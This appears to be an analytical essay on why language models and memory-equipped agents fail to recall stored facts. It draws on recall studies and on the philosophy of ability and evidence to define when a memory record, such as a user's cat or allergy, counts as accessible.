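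The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent without "thinking" (writing out intermediate text before answering). In models with built-in thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall without it. Newer models have since overtaken those in the study, so the exact rates may have changed.

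Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two prompts, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each prompt, it would encode 99 per cent of facts but know only 66 per cent of those, even though every prompt was equally easy. Real results are not independent, since a model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer another. GPT-5 also failed on about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded when the questions ran in the easier direction. The gap is therefore real, but its size depends on how strictly "known" is defined.

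Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular ones. The gap in recall was larger. Without thinking, the model recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Models also did worse on reversed questions, except when they could choose from several answers. A model that can't produce "Oasis" may still pick it from a list, much as Hart's subjects could recognize answers they had failed to recall.

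Thinking helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues argue that it helps models find the stored fact rather than work out the answer from other facts. They point out that the questions need no chain of reasoning, and that thinking corrected the answers for only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts a model had not encoded. They compare this to the way a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state thinks of related things until the word comes.

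These results make it more plausible that an agent asked about lilies would recall the danger to cats if it reasoned in writing before searching its memory. But the models in the study had been asked for the fact they were trying to recall, while a user who asks about a centrepiece hasn't asked about poison.

### Answers that never come out

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for more extreme failures. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. They trained it on other questions so that it couldn't learn the test answers.

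One measure of a model's knowledge pairs every correct answer to a question with every wrong one and counts how often the correct answer scores higher. One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs and put "BMW" first overall. A probe of the model's internal states ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. The model never produced "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes produced "Volvo".

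For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of a model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. Under stricter conditions, the figure was 7.2 per cent. The probe may have ranked some of these answers first by luck, especially where the model had given only a few different wrong answers.

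This looks like an answer that is stored but almost impossible to bring out by asking. But researchers trained the probe to use information in the activations, and the model itself may not be able to use that information. Using a probe is a little like opening the database oneself to find the cat record.

### When the cue contains part of the answer

If a model fails like a person with a word on the tip of the tongue, giving it the beginning of the answer should help. Sok and colleagues tried this with 16 open models. They put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let it continue. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so the model always had something left to produce.

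This one-token cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, and at least 40 per cent for all but the three weakest models. Random tokens made the models less accurate. The cue helped in all seven languages that Sok and colleagues tested, but relatively little in Russian, probably because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter. As with encoding specificity in people, a cue helps more when it identifies the target more precisely.

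The obvious objection is that the cue gives away part of the answer. If someone asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and adds that it begins with P, one can guess Paris without having known it. Tulving and Pearlstone faced a similar problem with category names. Sok and colleagues used what they call a crossed-cue control:

1. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, where one answer is Paris and the other is London.
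2. They used only questions for which the model hadn't considered the correct start among its likely first tokens, and chose pairs so that the correct and incorrect starts were about equally probable to the model.
3. They had the model answer each question twice, once from its own correct start and once from its partner's.
4. They compared how confidently the model continued, measured by how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible next tokens.

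A model guessing only from the first letter should continue "P" and "L" with equal confidence when asked about the 1900 Olympics. Each letter is right for one question and wrong for the other, so any tendency to continue a particular letter confidently cancels out.

The four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that they had some information about the answer beyond what the cue gave them. The effect is modest, however, so guessing probably accounts for some of the corrected errors. The correct and incorrect starts made the models change their answers about equally often. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer on 74 per cent of questions with the correct start and 78 per cent with the incorrect one.

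Separate evidence suggests that the models could reach many of these answers without a cue. Sok and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B reason in writing and gave it 16 attempts at each question. It answered correctly at least once on 77 per cent of the questions it had got wrong until given the cue, compared with 59 per cent of all the questions it had got wrong.

Finding the right start without help was much harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, as a person might run through the alphabet. For two-thirds of the questions, one of the resulting answers was correct, but the model was usually more confident in its original answer.

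### Whether models have anything like the feeling

In Brown and McNeill's model, a person who hears a definition may find the right word, realize that they don't know it, have it on the tip of their tongue, or settle on a wrong word, such as "compass" for "sextant", and think it is right. The errors in these studies of language models mostly resemble the last case. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were missing, partial or impossible to grade, and the rest were definite answers, right or wrong. The models were told to give short answers and nothing else, which may have made them less likely to express doubt.

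Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, came closer to the original procedure by giving three small models descriptions of 200 objects and asking the models to name each object. Qwen2-0.5B failed to name 65 objects whose descriptions it could still pick out when given the name. There were 33 such objects for SmolLM2-1.7B and 39 for Phi-3-mini.

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether the models had information about the missing names by copying activations from a model processing a description into another prompt and measuring how much more probable the right name became. The increase was smaller for objects the model had failed to name than for similar objects it had named. A second test, which compared the activations for a description with those for the name, showed no significant difference between the two groups of objects. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name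 was reduced in these failures but not absent.

The main comparison tested whether a model represented objects it couldn't name as consistently across two descriptions as objects it could name. Phi-3-mini apparently did. SmolLM2 seemed to represent the objects it couldn't name less consistently, but that result didn't hold up under further checks. Qwen2 had too few cases to draw a conclusion. These models are very small by current standards, and the comparisons used only 15 to 34 pairs of objects, so the study supports few firm conclusions. Cárdenas Piepereit didn't test whether the models could identify the first letter of a name they couldn't produce.

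None of these studies measured a feeling of knowing, so by Cleary and Schwartz's definition they found failures of recall, sometimes with recognition, but not tip-of-the-tongue states. Researchers can look for the functional part of that feeling without deciding whether a model can feel anything. They can test whether the model judges that an answer is in memory before it has found the answer.

Sok and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a feeling of knowing would have to distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it learned but couldn't retrieve, and either could make the model uncertain.

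Hart's method would be easy to adapt. After a model failed to answer a question, researchers could ask it to estimate its chances of recognizing the answer, and then give it a multiple-choice test. They could also check whether its estimates were higher for facts it had encoded, by Calderon and colleagues' definition. Deceptive questions like Koriat's would show whether the estimates reflected the stored fact or just whatever else the model retrieved. A model with accurate estimates could think only about questions where that was likely to help, and use an outside search for the rest.

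## Whether memory an agent would never search for is accessible

When the user asked about lilies, the agent's store held the record about the cat, but the agent's search missed it. Whether the record was accessible depends on what one requires of the query. There are at least four standards one could use:

1. *Possible query*: some query would return the record.
2. *Reason to search*: the agent could find the record by a search that it has reason to make.
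3. *Would search*: the agent would issue a query that returns the record when the record mattered.
4. *Accessed only*: the agent has actually accessed the record, and nothing else counts.

All but the last can be written in terms of queries. Let $m$ be the record, $k$ the cut-off, and $R(s)$ the set of queries that the agent has reason to issue in situation $s$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{possible query:} &\quad \exists q\; \text{rank}(m,q) \le k\\
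\text{reason to search:} &\quad \exists q \in R(s)\; \text{rank}(m,q) \le k\\
\text{would search:} &\quad P(m \text{ returned} \mid s) \ge t
\end{aligned}$$

The last line must hold in situations where the record matters, and $t$ is some fairly high probability. The standards don't simply run from weaker to stronger, because an agent may never make a search that it has good reason to make, and may make another out of habit for no good reason.

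### Turning the dial

The best argument for the possible-query standard starts from what the agent can do:

1. An agent with a search tool can issue any query that it can write.
2. One of those queries would return the record about the cat.
3. If an agent can do something that would bring a record into its context window, then it can bring that record into its context window.
4. A record that an agent can bring into its context window is accessible to it.
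5. Therefore the record about the cat is accessible.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Imagine a woman in front of a locked safe whose combination is 31, 7, 88. She can turn the dial to those numbers in that order, and the safe would then open. But she doesn't know the combination, so in an important sense she can't open the safe. Elga and Rayo mention a bank manager who opens a safe by turning its dials in exactly the right way, and they explain his success by the information he has access to. The woman could make the same movements, but she lacks that information.

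*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), a study of words such as "can" and "able", discusses a similar case. A plane is falling, and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot, while the others ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. Lizzie, who doesn't know which button it is, answers "I can!" She can press any of the hundred buttons, including the right one, but the crew would be right to fault her for that answer.

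On their analysis, a person can do something if, among the actions "practically available" to her, there is one that would bring it about if she tried it:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \iff \exists A \in \mathcal{A}:\; \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } A,\ S \text{ would } \varphi$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of practically available actions. An action normally belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ only if the agent knows that it is a way of reaching or avoiding the goal, given some description of her situation. If the description includes only what she knows, the reading of "can" is subjective, and pressing button seven isn't available to Lizzie as a way of turning on the autopilot. If the description includes all the relevant facts, the reading is objective, and a bystander who knows the wiring can truly say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot, since she just has to press button seven.

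Mandelkern and colleagues consider the argument that Lizzie can press the first button, and the second, and so on, that one of them is the winning button, and that she is therefore able to win. They think this argument is valid and that listing the buttons changes which actions count as available, so they would not reject the third premise as a fallacy. If they are right, the argument for the possible-query standard can also be sound, but only for an objective sense of "accessible". In that sense, the record is accessible because of facts about the store and the retriever, whether or not the agent is in a position to use them.

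An engineer who wants to know whether a record has been lost needs this objective sense of ability, which still has limits. In another of Mandelkern and colleagues' examples, an expert is throwing darts that are heavier than he realizes. He is objectively able to hit the bullseye, since he only has to compensate for the weight. A small child who can barely reach the board isn't, because nothing she could try would reliably produce a bullseye. Likewise, an agent is not objectively able to retrieve a record that no query returns.

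The first premise isn't true of every agent either. Some programs always search with the user's message, so the model can't issue its own queries and only the user can bring up the cat.

The safe comparison also makes the agent's task look harder than it is. Trying all million combinations of three numbers from 0 to 99 would take about 116 days at ten seconds each. The agent needed one short query, and language models generally know that lilies are poisonous to cats, which could have helped it think of that query. A closer comparison would be a safe whose combination is the woman's wedding date, though nobody has told her so. She knows the date, and if she thought of trying family anniversaries, she might open the safe in a few minutes.

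### Searches the agent has reason to make

The wedding date suggests asking which searches would make sense to the agent, given what it has to go on:

1. A record is accessible to an agent only if the agent can bring it into use deliberately.
2. An agent can do this deliberately only through a search that it could choose on the basis of what it already has to go on.
3. Therefore a record is accessible only if what the agent already has to go on gives it reason to make a search that would return the record.

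This is close to the subjective reading of "can". Epistemologists have argued over a similar condition because of evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the person's evidence supports it. Evidentialists have to explain which things stored in a person's memory are evidence she *has*.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* compares three views of which memories count as a person's evidence. In its example, a woman heard from a good source fifteen years ago that the newscaster Mick Stuppagin's reports are almost always wrong. The information is still in her long-term memory, but she can't recall it now. When a friend asks whether Stuppagin is reliable, she says yes, because most newscasters are. If her evidence includes everything in her memory, her belief is unjustified, though she couldn't discover this by reflection. If it includes only what is before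 her mind, it excludes the old warning, but also most of her reasons for trusting newscasters. On the third view, her evidence is whatever is easily available to her on reflection, which excludes the warning but includes those reasons.

The philosopher Kevin McCain gives an answer of this third kind, which Perrine describes in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018). On McCain's account, information is available to a person as evidence on a question if she is aware of it or is disposed to bring it to mind when she reflects on that question. He supports this with the example of Sara, who can recall some childhood memories easily and others only with particular kinds of prompting. She would need years of training and therapy to recall one memory, of rain on a certain day when she was three, and McCain thinks it implausible that this memory is evidence she has today.

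The cat record most resembles the memories that Sara recalls only with particular prompting. McCain's rule makes evidence relative to a question, much as an access table does, so it doesn't treat all of those memories alike. Under this rule, the agent has the record as evidence about whether the user keeps pets, but has it as evidence about the centrepiece only if thinking about centrepieces would bring the record up.

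Perrine objects that dispositions are the wrong thing to look at. He describes Ray, a prejudiced scientist whose own careful studies support one of his conclusions. Ray could summarize the studies if asked, but when he considers why the conclusion is true, he nearly always thinks of his prejudices instead. Under McCain's rule, the studies aren't part of Ray's evidence. Perrine finds this hard to believe, since a court could sensibly call Ray as an expert witness. Similarly, the agent in InMind recalled its user's nut allergy when asked, but then supplied a recipe with almond flour.

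Ray has every reason to think of his studies, because they bear directly on the question he is considering. Did the agent have reason to search for pets? One can treat this as a matter of costs and benefits. If $p$ is the probability that a search will find something that changes the answer, $B$ is the value of the change and $C$ is the cost of the search, then the search is worth making when

$$p B > C$$

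Suppose a search has a one in ten chance of improving the answer and costs a tenth of a cent. The search is worth making if a better answer is worth more than one cent, and a cat's life is worth far more. By contrast, each attempt to open the safe has a one in a million chance of success and takes ten seconds.

The agent can't make this calculation unless it has thought of the danger to cats. That knowledge is in the model's weights, but the agent may not have recalled it. We therefore have to decide whether unrecalled knowledge can give the agent a reason, and the same four standards apply to this knowledge as to the record. With people, we usually accept that it can. If a florist knows that lilies kill cats and sells them to a regular customer without asking about pets, we would say that she had reason to ask but didn't think of it. We wouldn't say this of a florist who had never heard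 of the danger.

If we apply the same standard to the agent, the cat record is accessible, at least to an agent that writes its own queries and would readily state the danger if asked about it. The case of InMind's user with a cognitive impairment, who wants advice on a username, is different. Almost any personal fact could conceivably bear on a username, so a search for the impairment is very unlikely to help.

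### Otto at the florist

The would-search standard requires that the agent actually find the record when it is needed, because a reason to search doesn't help the user if the agent never acts on it. The best-known related idea comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked.

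Whether Otto's mind extends into his notebook can be left aside. One of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers place on the notebook is useful either way: when its information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. Applied to queries, the condition supports the following argument:

1. Stored information does the work of memory only if it would guide the agent when it is relevant.
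2. A record in a store can guide the agent only once a query has returned it.
3. Therefore a record does the work of memory only if the agent would issue a query that returns it when it is relevant.
4. To be accessible is to be able to do the work of memory.
5. Therefore a record is accessible only if the agent would issue such a query when it is relevant.

But "consulting it" could mean opening the notebook or finding the right entry. The difference hardly matters when Otto is going to the museum, because he knows he needs an address. Suppose the notebook also says that a friend has a cat, and Otto is buying her flowers. He might open the notebook in the shop, check her street number, and leave with lilies, which are poisonous to cats. He consulted the notebook but never saw the entry about the cat, because he didn't know he needed it.

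Like Otto at the florist, the simple retrieval system in InMind searched its store for every question but seldom found the fact that an indirect question required. The condition must therefore concern how likely the agent is to find the record rather than how likely it is to search.

Another of Mandelkern and colleagues' examples, which they take from Keith Lehrer, supports this standard over any based only on what would happen if the agent tried. Larry has such a phobia of red sweets that nothing could induce him to take one from a bowl. He would presumably succeed if he tried, but it seems false that he is able to take one. Similarly, an agent would find out about the cat if it tried, but this is little help if no question about flowers ever leads it to try. The comparison is imperfect, because Larry's phobia makes taking a sweet an unreasonable choice for him, while a search for pets would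 be an excellent choice for the agent.

The argument's weak point is its second premise, that records come into use only through queries. Perrine's example of Hal suggests that the source of the prompt shouldn't matter so much. Hal has a very short attention span and can't follow a train of thought, so he can't decide to reflect on where his sister lives. But if anyone asks, he remembers visiting her and answers that she lives in Nashville. Perrine takes it as obvious that Hal knows this even while he is thinking about something else. For the agent, it would be better to require that something bring the record into use when it matters, whether that is the model's query, an automatic search or a line in a profile.

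### Counting only what has been accessed

All three standards so far apply to records that the agent isn't using. The philosopher Richard Feldman took a much stricter view of evidence in "Having Evidence" (1988). As Perrine reports it, Feldman held that a person has something available as evidence only if she is currently thinking of it. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* defends a related view, that a person's justification ultimately depends only on what she is mentally accessing at the time. Applied to an agent, the case for this restriction would go as follows:

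1. What it is reasonable for an agent to say depends only on what it has to go on at that moment.
2. At any moment, an agent has only what it is accessing to go on.
3. Therefore a record that the agent isn't accessing makes no difference to what it is reasonable for it to say.
4. A record that makes no such difference is not accessible in any sense that matters.
5. Therefore only accessed records are accessible.

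This fits some of our judgments about single answers. For example, we wouldn't call a model foolish for recommending lilies when nothing in its context mentions pets.

The argument has trouble with beliefs the agent isn't thinking about at that moment. The Harvard lecture handout *Defending Internalism* (2025) quotes an objection from Alvin Goldman's "Internalism Exposed" (1999). Goldman points out that at any time "the vast majority of one's beliefs are stored in memory", and that almost nothing in a person's conscious state justifies them. If only conscious states counted, nearly all of these beliefs would be unjustified. Perrine makes a similar point about knowledge. He knows that he lives in China, and he still knows it during dreamless sleep.

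The usual reply appeals to dispositions. The handout calls a belief dispositionally justified if, roughly, the person would be in conscious states that justified it if she considered the matter. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee, 2001) likewise lets justification depend on dispositional mental states as well as conscious ones. Perrine answers that if dispositional knowledge isn't knowledge, the sleeper still doesn't know where he lives. If it is, he has knowledge without a belief that his present evidence supports, which evidentialists deny is possible.

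The strict view is even odder for a language agent, because its context window may be empty between conversations, and it would then have no accessible memories of any user until the next message arrived. The fourth premise also makes "accessible" mean the same as "accessed", so we would need a new word to distinguish the cat record from a deleted one.

### Five hard cases

Most records meet either all of the standards or none of them. The user's name, for example, meets all of them whenever the agent is using it. In less ordinary cases, a record can meet some standards and fail others. Suppose again that the user asks about lilies and that the agent can write its own queries.

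An agent may find some records only by reading its whole store. Suppose the only trace of the cat is the remark "M. was on the sofa again." No sensible query about pets returns it, but a model that read every record in order could work out that M. is a cat. A query using the remark's exact words would return it, so it passes the possible-query standard. Whether the agent has reason to read everything depends on the size of the store. At 100 tokens each, 487 records take 48,700 tokens, which fits easily into a 200,000-token context window. Reading them all might be worthwhile before giving medical advice, but hardly before answering a question about flowers. With millions of records, it would rarely be worthwhile.

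Suppose the user mentions that a vase will stand beside the new sofa, and the agent's search happens to return a complaint that the cat has scratched the sofa. The agent has accessed the record, but it had no reason to expect that a search about a sofa would reveal a pet. Mandelkern and colleagues note that once a person has done something, we nearly always count it as having been available to her, whether or not it was reasonable. This may be why a lucky find makes a record seem to have been accessible all along. However, a child who hits one bullseye by accident still lacks the ability to hit bullseyes, and the agent would similarly miss the record next week if the user didn't mention the sofa.

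If the user complained about fur on the tablecloth, an automatic search would return the record of the cat, but the user doesn't complain, so the record isn't retrieved. As with Hal, the cue would have to come from someone else's words. The possibility of such a remark gives the agent no reason to search beyond any that its knowledge of lilies already gives it. Whether the record passes the would-search standard depends on how often users make such remarks when the cat matters.

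A scheduled reminder can bring up a record that the agent never searches for. Every morning at eight, for example, the program puts the line "give the cat its tablet" into the context window. Under the would-search standard, read literally, this record is inaccessible, even though the reminder works. This is another reason to ask whether anything would bring the record into use, rather than whether the agent would issue a query. But the reminder at eight doesn't help with a question about lilies asked at noon, unless the line is still in the window.

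If the program saves the text about the cat but crashes before computing its embedding, no query can return the record, because the retriever never compares it with anything. The record is "available" in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, but it fails every standard of accessibility. If the agent also has a tool for opening the underlying file, this becomes a case of reading the whole store. It also differs from the case of two records that no single query returns together, because an agent can usually collect those with two searches.

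| Record | Possible query | Reason to search | Would search | Accessed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found only by reading everything | Yes | In a small store, if enough is at stake | Rarely | No |
| Found by luck | Yes | Not by that search | No | Yes, this time |
| Brought up by a user's remark | Yes | Only if lilies suggest cats | If such remarks are common | No |
| Brought up by a reminder | Yes | Not needed for the tablet | For the tablet, if reminders count | While it is in the window |
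| Returned by no query | No | No | No | No |

The lucky find is the most awkward row, since the agent accesses a record that is not accessible by the would-search standard. The two are consistent because retrieving a record once by luck does not make the agent able to retrieve it in general.

### Memories that nothing will ever cue

People presumably have many memories that no smell, question or passing thought will ever bring back. If records an agent would never search for are inaccessible, then so are these memories, and one might object that this standard is too demanding.

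Someone may learn what to do if a pan of oil catches fire and never have a fire. Nothing ever cues the memory, but it would come to mind if the oil caught fire, so it is accessible by the would-search standard. An agent may likewise store an emergency contact's telephone number for years without needing it. Sara's rainy day is different because it wouldn't come to mind even if something important depended on it. It seems right to call that memory inaccessible, and most people would say she can't remember the day.

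So the same standard applies to people and agents, though more of a person's memories may meet it because she has more chances to be reminded.

### Which situations to count

Under the would-search standard, the result depends on which situations we count as ones where the record matters, and a different choice can reverse it. In the invented figures used earlier to explain retrievability, the search returned the cat record for one in five of the queries to which it was relevant. The rate would be 100 per cent if we counted only the direct question about the cat, and zero if we counted only the questions about plants.

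Ordinary claims about ability have this difficulty too. Mandelkern and colleagues analyse "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue" as the claim that, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, some action is available to her that would succeed if she tried it. "Suitable" and "normal" are both vague, and context has to settle what they mean. The sentence about Mary is still informative, and it would be false of most people.

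A claim that an agent's memory is accessible is much less vague if it names the situations. For example, anyone can test whether a record is "accessible when the user asks about pets, but not when the user asks about plants." Testing only direct questions is not enough to conclude that an agent remembers its user's allergies. Counting every situation in which the record would change the right answer is fairer, though it is more work.

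The threshold $t$ also has no obvious value. Finding a record nine times out of ten might be good enough for a restaurant preference but not nearly good enough for an allergy. One could raise the threshold with the stakes, or report the probability instead of applying a threshold.

### Looking for what one does not know

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Someone who already knows it doesn't need to look, and someone who doesn't know it won't know what to look for. The puzzle raises a problem for the reason-to-search standard, because an agent that knew about the cat would not need to search, and one that didn't would have no reason to search for a cat.

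To search for a record, an agent needs only a description that the record fits. The query "What animals live in the user's home?" returns the cat record without mentioning a cat, just as a person can look up the capital of Mongolia without knowing its name. The agent can search without believing that the record exists, as long as it might exist and checking takes little effort. Some searches need almost no description, such as fetching last week's chats by date or running the same check for allergies and pets before every answer.

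The puzzle partly remains when the agent has no suitable description to search with. For lilies, general knowledge supplies one, if the model thinks of it. When a user who works at Google asks about Apple shares, a careful adviser would probably ask about the user's employer. For the username, it's hard to see what the agent could have asked. "Is there anything about this user that I should know?" describes every record equally well and would return whatever happened to resemble those words. The reason-to-search standard therefore doesn't count every record as accessible, and it shouldn't, because for some facts the agent would have had no more reason to run the right search than hundreds of others.

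### Consciousness, knowledge and words

The accessed-only standard comes closest to capturing access consciousness, because a record the agent hasn't yet retrieved isn't directly available. But the standard should also count content that is poised for use, even if the model isn't using it at this instant. The would-search standard is too weak to capture access consciousness. An agent that always retrieved the cat record when lilies came up would have an excellent memory, but before each retrieval the record would be no more access conscious than it is now.

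Belief and knowledge call for a more lenient condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common picture of belief, in which a fact is stored in memory and "accessed or recalled when necessary". The words "when necessary" amount to a would-search condition. By that condition, an agent that recalls its user's cat for questions about pets but not for questions about plants is somewhere between believing and not believing that the user has a cat. Jack is in a similar position with his neighbour's name.

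We are more generous with "know". Perrine's sleeper and Hal both know things that only a question would bring out, and we naturally say that the agent knew about the cat but failed to think of it. For most purposes, reliably answering a direct question seems to be enough to count as knowing. But knowledge requires more than retrieval. Perrine recounts another problem associated with Goldman, in which Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy, Sid read it in the *National Enquirer*, and both have forgotten where. Goldman holds that their beliefs are not equally justified. Harvard reports Conee and Feldman's answer to such cases, which is that both people may be justified but only the one with the good source has knowledge. A memory store can have the same problem when a summary keeps "the user is allergic to penicillin" but drops whether the user said so or a model guessed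 it.

The reason-to-search standard is most useful for criticism. If the agent recommends lilies, the complaint that it should have checked its memory for pets makes sense only if it had a reason and a way to check. If the program allows only the user's message as a search query, the complaint applies to the program's designers.

Some of the remaining disagreement is verbal. Two people might agree on where the cat record ranks for every query, how often the agent would write each query, and what was in its context window when it answered. If one of them calls the record accessible and the other doesn't, they disagree only about the word, unless something else depends on it, such as whether the agent's advice was justified or whether a company may tell its customers that the assistant remembers their allergies. The possible-query standard would be badly misleading in the company's case. A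 customer who hears that the assistant remembers an allergy will expect it to come up when she asks for a recipe, so an allergy that the agent would never search for is not accessible in the sense she needs.
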